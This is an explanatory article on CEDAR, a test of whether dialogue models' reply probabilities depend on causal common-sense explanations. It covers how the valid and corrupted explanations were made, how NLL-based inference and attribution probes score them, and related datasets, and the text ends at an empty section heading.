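# Likelihood tests of whether dialogue models understand why a reply makes sense

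## What is being asked when we ask whether a model understands its reply?

A response generation model is a language model trained to produce the next turn of a conversation from the turns before it. Such models often reply sensibly, but they may not understand the everyday facts that make a reply sensible. A likelihood test is one way to investigate whether they do. Researchers give the model a sentence that explains a human reply, then a corrupted version of the same sentence, and check which makes the reply more probable. *Probing Causal Common Sense in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) introduced this test for dialogue under the name CEDAR.

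The main example is a short exchange between two friends. The first says it is the second's lucky day and, when asked why, explains that a buyer has turned up for the house. The second replies "I'm so happy" and adds that hiring a real estate agent was a good idea. Most readers will follow this easily, but the text never mentions that the second speaker owns the house and wants to sell it, or that people are glad when they get something they want. Without those facts, the reply is puzzling. A tenant who heard that the landlord had found a buyer might answer differently.

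Implicit common sense is everyday knowledge of this kind, which makes a reply reasonable but goes unsaid. *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation* (Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021), a companion study, gives another example. Someone mentions having to perform in front of a thousand people tomorrow, and a friend says, "Relax, you'll do great!" The friend has concluded that the speaker is nervous, though the speaker never said so. For the purposes of the test, whether a model understands its reply is the fairly narrow question of whether this unspoken link affects the probability the model assigns to the reply.

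### How a language model gives a reply a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the usual way of choosing the pieces, byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of pieces that often occur together. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

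Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Once "all" joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and "the" now gets 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is the product of the two steps, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length:

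P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". P(A | B) is a conditional probability, the probability of A once B is in place. Response generation is the case where B is the conversation so far, the history H, and A is the reply, the response R. If the reply consists of the tokens r₁ to rₘ, then

P(R | H) = P(r₁ | H) × P(r₂ | H, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | H, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

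A chatbot uses these probabilities to write by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. A researcher can also use them to score a reply that a person wrote, by feeding the reply to the model and reading off the probability it gives to each token. CEDAR scores replies this way.

We can question a model by comparing two such scores. To find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" is a positive sentence, Jurafsky and Martin suggest giving the model a text that ends where the answer should come, and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. We can also keep a reply fixed, change the context before it, and check whether the reply's probability changes.

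Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so long texts have tiny probabilities and researchers correct for length. Perplexity, a common corrected measure, is P(text) raised to the power −1/n for a text of n tokens. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is about as unsure at each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely candidates, so lower is better. CEDAR uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average negative log-likelihood per token.

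A high P(R | H) does not show whether the model understands the reply. The words "lucky day" a few turns earlier may be enough to make "I'm so happy" a likely reply, even if the model has learned nothing about what selling a house involves.

### Why the reason goes unsaid

People usually don't state the reasons behind their replies, so researchers often can't look for those reasons in the text. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described talk as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to contribute what the exchange requires at each stage. His two maxims of quantity are that speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires and no more informative than that. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

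Zhou and colleagues rest their argument on the second of these maxims, but Grice himself called it disputable. He thought that saying too much might only waste time, and that a separate maxim, to be relevant, might already rule it out. He also gave a reason in its favour, which is that people who receive surplus information tend to look for the point of it. In the house example, a friend who replied "I'm so happy, because I own that house and wanted to sell it" would leave the listener wondering why they had spelled this out. Whichever maxim applies, speakers leave the reason unsaid, so it is also missing from the recorded conversations from which dialogue models learn.

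Speakers can leave things out because they rely on common ground. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines this as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. The term seems to go back to Grice's lectures of 1967, according to Stalnaker (2002). Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately, each knows she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. Her visit becomes common ground between them if she tells both in one message.

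Clark separates two kinds of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as dentists or English speakers. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have had together. In CEDAR, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that what speakers already know about each other can shape a reply, but they study only knowledge that nearly everyone shares.

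Their own example involves both communal and personal common ground. The knowledge that sellers welcome buyers is communal, but the two friends know from their shared past that this speaker is the seller. An outsider has to work that out, partly from the reply itself, and a model reading the exchange is always an outsider. Clark argues that even in its own conversations a chatbot has little personal common ground to draw on, because it has no biography.

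### A sentence in place of common sense

Zhou and colleagues treat common sense as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that influences the data without appearing in them. They write CS for it and replace P(R | H) with P(R | H, CS), the probability of the reply given both the conversation and the background knowledge. In the standard treatment of a latent variable, one would then average over all the values it could take:

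P(R | H) = Σ P(CS | H) × P(R | H, CS)

That works when the possible values can be listed, as with the topics of a document, but nobody has such a list for common sense. CEDAR replaces CS with something more practical, a one-sentence written explanation, E, of what might have caused the reply. In the house example, one candidate is roughly "I want to make sure my house is sold, and that motivates me to hire a real estate agent." To justify this, the paper cites psychological work from the 1980s that closely ties common sense to the ability to explain why people behave as they do.

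Replacing the abstract variable with a written explanation, E, makes the question testable. Because E is text, a model can compute P(R | H, E) directly, and a researcher can corrupt E. The corrupted version, E′, loses either its logic alone or both its logic and its grammar. If the model uses the reason, the reply should be more probable after E than after E′.

A single explanatory sentence also leaves out much of the knowledge behind a reply, and Zhou and colleagues accept that different people would explain the same reply differently. A model might rely on one of those other explanations, in which case the given sentence wouldn't help it. The sentences are also causal, so they leave out other kinds of common sense, such as the social knowledge that good news calls for a warm response.

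Explanations also differ in how much they add to the dialogue. Another candidate for the house example is that finding a buyer causes the speaker to be happy. Everything in this explanation except the word "causes" is already in the dialogue. A puzzled reader would need to know that the speaker owns the house and wants to sell it, and the explanation states neither fact.

Inserting an explanation before the reply also means the model has to score the reply in a rather odd conversation, since by Grice's account cooperative speakers would leave such common sense unsaid. In addition, the explanation's writer, human or machine, starts from an existing reply and works out what led to it, whereas the friend in the example knew about the house before speaking. P(R | H, E) is therefore a stand-in for P(R | H, CS), and how good a stand-in it is is debatable.

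### Damaging the conversation to see what a model uses

When CEDAR appeared, it was already an established method to damage a model's input and measure how the probability of a fixed reply changed. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues applied this method to the conversation history in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019). They assumed that if a change destroys some kind of information and the reply's probability hardly changes, the model was making little use of that information.

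They trained three types of model on intact conversations. Two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. One of these also had attention, which lets a model look back at particular earlier tokens. The third was a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, which relies on attention throughout. The conversations came from four datasets: everyday talk (DailyDialog), chat between people with assigned personas (Persona Chat), a game of finding a mutual friend (MutualFriends) and synthetic restaurant bookings (bAbI dialog).

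The researchers damaged the dialogue history only at test time, in ten ways, and recorded how much the perplexity of the true reply rose. On DailyDialog, they averaged the rises over five runs.

| Change to the history | LSTM (perplexity 32.90 before the change) | LSTM with attention (29.65) | Transformer (28.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last turn | 1.70 | 4.76 | 3.28 |
| Shuffle the turns | 3.35 | 2.54 | 0.82 |
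| Reverse the turns | 4.04 | 3.31 | 1.25 |
| Drop the first turn | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Drop the last turn | 5.08 | 4.84 | 2.43 |
| Drop 30% of words | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.20 |
| Drop all verbs | 0.87 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| Drop all nouns | 1.06 | 2.22 | 2.60 |
| Shuffle words within each turn | 3.37 | 2.82 | 0.15 |
| Reverse words within each turn | 3.10 | 3.29 | 0.26 |

Shuffling the words in every turn makes a conversation gibberish, but it raised the LSTM's perplexity by only about 10 percent and the transformer's by about half of one percent. On Persona Chat, the transformer's perplexity rose by 0.01. Removing the nouns raised the same transformer's perplexity by 2.60 on DailyDialog, so it was using the words themselves but hardly using their order. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something like a bag of words, a representation that records which words a text contains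 but not how they are arranged.

The method detects a dependence when there is one. In the restaurant bookings, shuffling the turns raised the plain LSTM's perplexity, initially 1.28, by more than 43. The transformer's rose by only 0.38.

One of their examples shows why the premise is appealing and where it is weak. A customer asks a shop assistant where to find Chinese-style clothing and mentions wanting a silk coat, and the assistant leads the way. The LSTM with attention continues with "How much is it?" When the researchers scramble the words in every turn, it produces exactly the same reply. A person who saw only the scrambled words could still make out a shop, a customer and a coat, and might well guess the same question, so the identical reply is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. Insensitivity to a change is most informative when the change removes something the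 reply depends on, and even then it may not prove a lack of understanding.

Scrambling is also a crude test of common sense. If a reply becomes less probable after a jumble of words, the model may be reacting only to bad English. Zhou and colleagues kept three such scrambling operations but applied them to the explanation instead of the history. They also added three corruptions that leave the explanation grammatical but break its reasoning. A model that distinguishes the original explanation, E, from the corrupted version, E′, in those three cases has to be responding to something other than broken grammar.

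The dialogue models of 2019 to 2021 are now outdated. Sankar and colleagues' transformer had two layers, and general-purpose chat models have since replaced specialised systems of the kind that CEDAR tested. Researchers are still interested in the question, however. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to prompt a model to write a reply for each of several common-sense concepts, and then to rank the concepts by how well they fit each reply.

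The older test also still applies to chat models. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes how a chat system joins its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier answers into one string, which the model continues with new tokens. A current chatbot therefore assigns a probability P(R | H), as a model from 2019 did, and inserting an explanation into the string can raise or lower it.

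## How are valid and incoherent explanations made?

Comparing a reply's probability after a valid explanation, E, and after a corrupted one, E′, requires both explanations. To produce them, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write candidate explanations, asked people to reject the bad ones, and made corrupted versions of the rest using fixed rules. They did this on a small scale for an April 2021 preprint, then repeated it with three times as many dialogues for the version published that November, *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021).

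### From dialogues to candidate explanations

The published version uses 1,200 dialogues, 300 from each of four datasets. DailyDialog, which Sankar and colleagues also used, contains everyday conversations. In EmpatheticDialogues, one person describes an emotional experience and another responds. MuTual tests whether a system can work out the next turn of a conversation from the facts, attitudes and intentions in earlier turns. The rest come from the companion study on commonsense-focused dialogues, for which researchers collected new conversations based on situations in SocialIQA, a set of questions about social common sense.

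In each dialogue, the last turn is the response, R, and the earlier turns are the history, H. Zhou and colleagues filtered out short turns and kept only dialogues containing at least one pair of concepts directly linked in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday knowledge that joins words and short phrases through relations such as "causes" or "is motivated by". This filter makes a dialogue more likely to involve some common sense, but a link between two words doesn't guarantee that the reply depends on it. ConceptNet is also noisy. For example, it lists eating breakfast as a requirement for killing.

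The candidate explanations come from a model trained to explain children's stories. Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (*GLUCOSE*, 2020) collected the training data from 371 crowd workers, who read 4,881 five-sentence stories in language suited to children aged five to eight. In one story, a boy called Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. For a chosen sentence, such as the one where Gage turns his bike, workers could fill in ten kinds of causal statement, five about what led to the event and five about what followed.

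CEDAR uses only the five categories that cover what came before: an event, an emotion or basic drive, a location, a possession and any other attribute. In Gage's case, the event is a car turning in front of him, the drive is wanting safety, the location is close to a car, and the possession is a bike. The worker marked other attributes as not applicable.

Every GLUCOSE statement has three parts: an antecedent that gives the cause, a connective such as "causes" or "enables" that gives the relation, and a consequent that gives the thing explained. Mostafazadeh and colleagues chose this form after pilot studies of how people explain stories in their own way. They concluded that explanations should not be entirely free-form if different people's answers were to agree. They also merged "cause" and "enable" into one category because workers often disagreed about which applied.

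Workers paired each statement about a story with a general rule, and the full collection has about 670,000 statements and rules. Mostafazadeh and colleagues used most of it to train the 770-million-parameter version of T5, a model that takes one text as input and writes another. They had people rate its explanations of new stories from 0 to 3. In the "other attributes" category, T5's statements about the story averaged 2.5, the same as statements by people, while GPT-2 without this training averaged 0.6. People scored clearly higher than T5 in most of the other categories.

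Zhou and colleagues took this T5 model as it was. They joined all the turns of a dialogue into one text, put asterisks around the reply, and added a number from 1 to 5 at the front to select the kind of cause. For the house example, the model produced these five candidates:

| Kind of cause | Antecedent | Consequent | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | I found a buyer for the house | I am so happy | causes |
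| Emotion | I want to make sure my house is sold | I hire a real estate agent | motivates |
| Location | I am in a house | I am so happy | enables |
| Possession | I possess a house | I am so happy | enables |
| Attribute | I have an agent | I knew hiring a real estate agent was a good idea | enables |

The connective goes between the two statements, so the location candidate reads "I am in a house enables I am so happy." There were five candidates for each of 1,200 dialogues, or 6,000 in all.

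The move from stories to conversations made it less clear who these sentences refer to. A story usually refers to its characters by name, but both people in a dialogue call themselves "I", and the text that T5 received did not label the speakers. In the event candidate, the "I" who found a buyer is the friend and the "I" who is happy is the owner of the house, but someone who read the sentence alone would take them for the same person. The sentence nevertheless appears in the published paper as an example of a verified explanation.

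### Why people checked the explanations instead of writing them

In the April version, Zhou and colleagues gave cost as the reason for not asking people to write explanations. By November they had a better reason, from several rounds of pilot studies in which workers wrote explanations from scratch. The quality varied widely because the task was so open-ended. It is easier for people to agree on whether a given sentence explains a reply than to write the same sentence independently.

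This method limits the dataset to explanations that T5 produced. If the obvious reason for a reply wasn't among the five candidates, the annotators could not add it. The remaining explanations also share the stiff GLUCOSE form, which few people would use in conversation.

A candidate had to meet three criteria to count as valid, and Zhou and colleagues illustrate each with a failure from the house example.

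The explanation has to be relevant, so it must explain the reply and not something else in the dialogue. "I possess a house enables I live in a house" fails because the reply isn't about living in a house. One annotator training question used a subtler case, "I found a buyer for the house enables Today is a lucky day." The correct answer was that this is irrelevant to the reply, although it reasonably explains the friend's opening remark.

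A valid explanation also has to be non-trivial. T5 sometimes copied an earlier turn and presented it as the cause. In the failing example, the antecedent is "I found a buyer for the house" and the consequent is the entire reply, word for word. Zhou and colleagues wanted implicit knowledge, but this explanation only asserts that one turn led to the next.

Finally, the explanation has to be plausible as a cause of the reply. "I am in a house enables I am so happy" fails because being in a house isn't why the speaker is happy. Annotators were told to reject explanations that need several steps of reasoning between cause and effect. That rule favours short, direct explanations and may have excluded some correct ones that leave more for the reader to fill in.

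Trivial and non-trivial explanations can be hard to tell apart. The verified event explanation uses the same antecedent as the failing example, copied in full from the friend's turn. It differs only in shortening the reply to "I am so happy" and replacing "motivates" with "causes". The annotators' instructions allowed some reuse of words from the history but treated a complete copy of a turn as trivial, so this explanation could also have been judged trivial. GLUCOSE may have encouraged such copying. Mostafazadeh and colleagues accepted statements that linked two events already in the story, because they considered stating the causal link useful in itself. In about a third of the 100 sets of event explanations they checked, no worker had added anything from outside the story.

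### How many candidates passed

Annotators first took a qualification test of eight questions in four pairs. Each pair had a practice question, followed by feedback, and then a question that counted. Two of the pairs tested plausibility because it was the hardest criterion to judge. Three people then assessed each candidate explanation, and Zhou and colleagues accepted it only if all three agreed that it met all three criteria.

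They describe these judges as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but later in the same section they attribute the results to "three in-house annotators". That phrase may be left over from the April version, where it fits.

Of the 6,000 candidates, 55 percent passed as relevant, 73 percent as non-trivial and 37 percent as plausible. Only 26 percent met all three criteria, which left 1,560 valid explanations, an average of 1.3 per dialogue. The criteria overlap, since we would expect only about 15 percent to meet all three if the criteria were independent (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.37). Plausibility ruled out the most candidates, and about 70 percent of the explanations that all three judges found plausible were valid.

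Emotions had the highest overall pass rate, at 33 percent, followed by events at 31 percent, attributes at 29 percent, possessions at 24 percent and locations at 13 percent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many dialogues have no plausible location to find because the place has nothing to do with the reply. The way they used the generator probably made this worse. GLUCOSE's workers could mark a category as not applicable, and on average they filled in only 4.5 of the ten. For CEDAR, Zhou and colleagues requested a location for every dialogue, even when it didn't matter, which leads to answers such as "I am in a house."

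As a result, roughly 770 of the 1,560 valid explanations concern emotions or events, and only about 155 concern locations. This makes CEDAR a weaker test of knowledge about locations, such as whether a model knows that someone has to be in a kitchen to cook.

The April version had 400 dialogues, 100 from each dataset, and 2,000 candidates. The three annotators were project members who had attended three workshops on the criteria, and each candidate was judged by only one of them. To check consistency, all three rated a sample of 100 explanations, and they agreed on the validity of 73 percent. About 31 percent of the candidates passed, or some 620 explanations. Locations again had the lowest pass rate, at 17.5 percent.

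| | April 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 400 | 1,200 |
| Candidate explanations | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Judgements needed to pass | One annotator | Three out of three |
| Relevant | 73% | 55% |
| Non-trivial | 92% | 73% |
| Plausible | 36% | 37% |
| Valid overall | about 31% | 26% |

Requiring three people to agree should lower every rate. The rates for relevance and non-triviality fell, but the rate for plausibility barely changed. The new judges may have been more lenient about plausibility than the project's own members, or the additional dialogues may have been easier to explain. Three people instead of one approved each explanation in the published set, which makes the valid explanation in each pair more trustworthy.

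### Six ways to break an explanation

Zhou and colleagues then made the incoherent half of each pair by corrupting the valid explanations in six ways. Three are logical corruptions, which keep the grammar, and three are complete corruptions, which don't. Their published example starts from the valid explanation "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy."

| Corruption | Result | What it destroys | What it leaves intact |
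|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped (logical) | I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house | The direction of cause and effect | Every word, and both clauses |
| Negated (logical) | I found a buyer for the house does not cause I am so happy | The claim that the events are linked | Both clauses and their order |
| Incorrect (logical) | I am in a house causes I am so happy | The actual reason | The sentence form and, in this case, the effect |
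| Shuffled (complete) | buyer so found am causes I happy house I a the for | Word order, and with it grammar and logic | Every word |
| Dropped (complete) | I found a the house causes am happy | About 30 percent of the words | The order of the remaining words |
| Reversed (complete) | happy so am I causes house the for buyer a found I | The normal reading direction | Every word, and which words are neighbours |

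Swapping, shuffling and reversing all keep the same words. A model that treats its input as a bag of words, as Sankar and colleagues suspected their transformer did, could not distinguish any of the three from the original. To detect a swap, a model has to encode which clause comes before "causes" and have some information about which order makes sense. Shuffling is much easier to detect, because almost no random arrangement of words follows English word order.

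Negation changes the meaning by adding only two words. The corrupted sentence still mentions the buyer, the house and the happiness, so it stays as close to the topic of the reply as the original.

For the incorrect type, which the figure in the published paper labels "invalid", Zhou and colleagues used a candidate explanation of the same reply that annotators had rejected. It is the only corruption that introduces a different idea, and the only one that depends on human judgement. A dialogue has no incorrect explanation if all its candidates passed, but this can't have happened often, because annotators rejected three-quarters of the candidates. In another example, from the April version, the valid explanation is "my friend is insecure causes I hope he changes", and the incorrect one replaces the friend's insecurity with "I possess friendship".

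Dropping removes words at random, so how much it damages an explanation depends partly on chance. In the house example it removed "buyer", the word that conveys most of the explanation. If it had removed "a", "the" and "so" instead, the sentence might still have been easy to understand.

The logical corruptions are also only as grammatical as the originals. "Causes I am so happy" isn't good English, so a model trained on ordinary conversation may assign a low probability to the valid sentence too. And reversing or negating a sentence by rule doesn't guarantee that the result is false, which matters when interpreting a low score.

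Making one corrupted version of each type for each of the 1,560 valid explanations would give 9,360 pairs, minus the cases in which no incorrect candidate exists. Using rules makes this number feasible because no one has to write the corrupted sentences.

### How other datasets obtain explanations and implausible replies

In *CIDER*, Ghosal, Hong and colleagues (2021) gave people more of the work and had three PhD students annotate 807 dialogues. The students marked links between two phrases in a dialogue rather than writing sentences, and chose the relation for each link from a fixed list that included "causes", "has prerequisite" and "social rule". In a conversation where Gordon turns up late and says he missed the bus, one link is that missing the bus caused the lateness. Two other annotators checked every link, and a third broke ties. This produced 4,539 links, of which 95.5 percent were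 implicit, meaning that a reader has to infer them.

CIDER's false links resemble CEDAR's logical corruptions. Ghosal and colleagues reversed the direction of a link, replaced its relation with another, replaced one of its phrases, or combined these changes. They did not reverse relations such as "similar to" and "located near", because those remain true in both directions. They also reduced words to their dictionary forms so that a classifier couldn't use grammatical endings as clues. In a test with eight false links for every valid one, a version of the language model RoBERTa recognised 77 percent of the valid links, but even after training on such examples, only 37 percent of the links it accepted were valid.

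Annotators did write full sentences for the follow-up dataset, *CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022). They saw a dialogue with one turn highlighted and wrote its cause, its prerequisite, what motivated it, what might happen next, or how the listener might feel. The dataset contains about 53,000 answers on nearly 5,700 dialogues. Roughly 80 percent of the answers are speculative, meaning the dialogue doesn't settle them. For example, when Linda has gained weight over the winter, an annotator suggests that she didn't exercise regularly, although nobody mentions exercise.

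This is closer to the unstated knowledge that CEDAR targets than a sentence that joins two existing turns. It also suggests that people can write usable explanations with enough supervision. The CICERO team hired only annotators who had 95 percent of their answers approved on 50 trial dialogues, and gave them feedback throughout. Three other annotators then reviewed the results and approved 86 percent.

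To create wrong answers for CICERO, a T5 model wrote sentences that contradicted the human answers, and a filtering procedure repeatedly replaced those that a classifier could easily spot. People then checked the remaining answers and found that in about 14 percent of cases, at least one supposedly wrong answer was acceptable. CEDAR uses a simpler method to make its corruptions, but the CICERO figure is a reason not to assume that a sentence is false just because of how it was produced.

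*CRoW* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2023) had workers change the reply so that it no longer made sense, leaving the rest of the conversation alone. The method was based on the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences in which a small change reverses the meaning. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" becomes the suitcase. For dialogue, the workers were given CIDER's links, so they knew which piece of commonsense knowledge to violate. They could change at most five words, and the new reply had to contradict that knowledge, be wrong for the context and still be on topic. In one case, the original reply mentioned getting a promotion and the altered one mentions getting fired.

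At least two of three validators had to approve each rewrite before experts gave it a final check. The dialogue part of CRoW has 3,548 examples built on 1,169 conversations. The rewrites are more natural than CEDAR's corrupted explanations, and people have confirmed that they are wrong. But the two replies in a CRoW pair contain different words, and one may be more probable simply because its words are more common. CEDAR's inference probe avoids this problem by scoring the same reply both times.

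## How do probabilities become a score?

For each pair of explanations, CEDAR compares two numbers: the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the reply after the valid explanation, E, and its NLL after the corrupted one, E′. NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives a text, and Zhou and colleagues average it over the tokens. For a reply of m tokens, r₁ to rₘ, this gives

NLL(R | H, E) = −(1/m) × [ln P(r₁ | H, E) + ln P(r₂ | H, E, r₁) + … + ln P(rₘ | H, E, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)]

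With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 1 adds 0 to the sum, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. A lower NLL therefore means a more probable reply.

### The inference probe

The inference probe tests whether P(R | E, H) is higher than P(R | E′, H). For a single pair, the procedure is as follows:

1. Join the history and the valid explanation into one text.
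2. Add the human reply, and read off the probability the model gives to each of the reply's tokens. The tokens of the history and the explanation don't count towards the score.
3. Average the negative logarithms to get NLL(R | H, E).
4. Replace E with E′, leave everything else as it was, and score the same reply again to get NLL(R | H, E′).
5. Subtract the first score from the second. The difference is ΔNLL, and the model passes on this pair if it is positive.

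The model writes nothing during the test, so its writing skill doesn't directly affect the result. The way the texts are joined might affect it, since a label such as "Explanation:" before the inserted sentence could change how a model processes that sentence. *CEDAR*, the project web page by Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, still marks the link to the code as "coming up soon", so it doesn't help anyone reproduce the exact format.

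Two figures summarise the results over many pairs. Probe accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive ΔNLL, and the mean ΔNLL shows how large the differences are. CEDAR has 1,560 valid explanations, or about 390 per dataset. On 390 pairs, a model that guessed would have an expected accuracy of 0.5 and would score between roughly 0.45 and 0.55 about 95% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.53 on one dataset is not evidence that a model does better than chance. An accuracy well below 0.5 means that the model regularly assigns the reply a higher probability after the incoherent explanation.

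### A worked example

Suppose the reply in the house example were only "I'm so happy", split into four tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability after E | Negative log | Probability after E′ | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 'm | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| so | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| happy | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Sum | | 3.73 | | 4.14 |
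| Average (NLL) | | 0.93 | | 1.03 |

ΔNLL is 1.03 − 0.93, or about 0.10, so the model passes. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.024 for the whole reply after E and 0.016 after E′, so the reply is 1.5 times as probable after the valid explanation.

Here the gain comes entirely from "I" and "so". The probability of "happy", the word that the explanation should make more likely, is 0.2 both times. An average over all the tokens hides this, which is a reason to consider scoring a key word instead of the whole reply.

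A ΔNLL of 0.10 sounds small next to a ratio of 1.5 because the averaging has divided the difference by four. To recover the ratio for the whole reply, we multiply by the number of tokens and undo the logarithm:

P(R | H, E) / P(R | H, E′) = e^(m × ΔNLL)

The probability ratio implied by a given ΔNLL therefore depends heavily on reply length. Over 15 tokens, a ΔNLL of 0.03 makes the reply about 1.6 times as probable after the valid explanation, while a ΔNLL of 0.40 makes it about 400 times as probable. Over four tokens, the ratios are only about 1.1 and 5.

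Neither a total log-probability nor a per-token average is obviously the right score. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is about training models to reason, defines both for a reference answer. Using totals gives long replies more influence on the mean. Using averages treats long and short replies alike, but if an explanation affects only one word of a reply, its measured effect shrinks as the reply gets longer. The choice can't change which inference in a pair scores higher, because the reply has the same number of tokens both times.

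### When accuracy and mean ΔNLL disagree

Accuracy counts a ΔNLL of 0.001 as a full success, the same as a ΔNLL of 0.40. The mean takes size into account, but a few extreme pairs can dominate it. Here are two imaginary models tested on the same five pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Accuracy | Mean ΔNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.60 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
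| Model B | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.30 | +0.26 | 0.4 | +0.10 |

Model A is better by accuracy and Model B by mean ΔNLL. Model A might be slightly but consistently sensitive to good explanations, with one odd failure, perhaps caused by a rare word. Explanations might strongly affect Model B's predictions when it recognises the situation and have no effect otherwise. Its three negative values are close enough to zero that they could be noise, but accuracy counts each as a failure.

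The two measures can also disagree on real data. In CEDAR, DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, had an accuracy of 0.57 on DailyDialog but a mean ΔNLL of −0.01. The two figures are best read together, and a plot of all the individual differences would be better still.

### The attribution probe

CEDAR's other test reverses the roles, so that the reply becomes part of the context and the model scores the explanation. The attribution probe tests whether P(E | H, R) is higher than P(E′ | H, R):

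1. Join the history and the reply, and add the prompt "Why?"
2. Score the valid explanation as the continuation, averaging over the explanation's own tokens.
3. Replace it with the corrupted explanation, and score that.
4. Subtract as before. A positive ΔNLL is a pass.

This test compares the probabilities of two different texts, and a text can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the reply. It still looks like the more natural test, since people ask each other why they said something.

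Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, describe a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely someone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. An ungrammatical sentence can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more common. For example, GPT-2 gives a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely mention several moons. Hu and colleagues argue that comparing probabilities can still reveal what a model has learned about grammar if the two sentences have nearly the same message and differ by a single error.

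CEDAR's pairs don't meet that condition. A shuffled explanation contains many errors, so a model can give it a low probability without using the reply. An incorrect explanation has a different meaning from the correct one. "I am in a house" is plainer than "I found a buyer for the house", and a model may give it a higher probability after almost any conversation.

Bayes' theorem shows how this affects the score. If all the probabilities came from one consistent distribution, then

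P(E | H, R) / P(E′ | H, R) = [P(R | H, E) / P(R | H, E′)] × [P(E | H) / P(E′ | H)]

The attribution probe measures the left side, before any averaging by length, and the inference probe measures the first factor on the right. The last factor compares how probable the two explanations are before the reply appears. Grammar and word frequency affect the attribution score through this factor. Suppose the reply is 1.5 times as probable after E as after E′, as in the worked example, but E′ uses more common words and is four times as probable as E given the history alone. The product is 1.5 × 0.25, or about 0.38, so the same model passes the inference probe and fails the attribution probe. If E′ is gibberish and a million times less probable than E, the model passes the attribution probe even if neither explanation affects the reply.

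Language models don't follow this equation exactly. The two probes order the texts differently, and only one includes "Why?", so a model can give probabilities that no single distribution would produce. The equation is still a good guide to what each score contains.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect on a different task, a set of questions called COPA in which a model chooses between two possible causes or results. One question begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 wrongly gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. When the researchers instead scored "the bar closed" after each option, the same model chose "it was 3 AM".

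Changing the time to 3:30 AM gives an equally good answer, but when GPT-3 scored the option itself, the log-probability fell from about −16 to about −20, making the new wording roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, where the option is only the context, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 for both times. Different wordings of one idea compete for probability only when they are the text being scored.

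As a check, Holtzman and colleagues ignored the question and chose whichever option was more probable by itself. This scored between 55 and 57 percent on the original COPA, so the wording alone slightly favored the correct option. On the reversed version, it scored exactly 50 percent for every model because the text being scored was always the same. Correcting for the text's length or how common it was made no difference there either. The inference probe also scores one fixed text, so it has the same advantage.

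Length also causes a problem for the attribution probe. Negating an explanation adds words and the dropped version loses some, so the averages being compared cover different numbers of tokens. For example, an explanation of 10 tokens with an average NLL of 3.0 has a total of 30, while one of 12 tokens with an average of 2.6 has a total of 31.2, so the longer one scores better by average but worse by total.

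To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as the word "because" alone. A similar correction for the attribution probe would score each explanation with and without the reply, and count only how much the reply raises its probability. By the equation above, the corrected score would measure roughly what the inference probe already measures.

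### The missing condition

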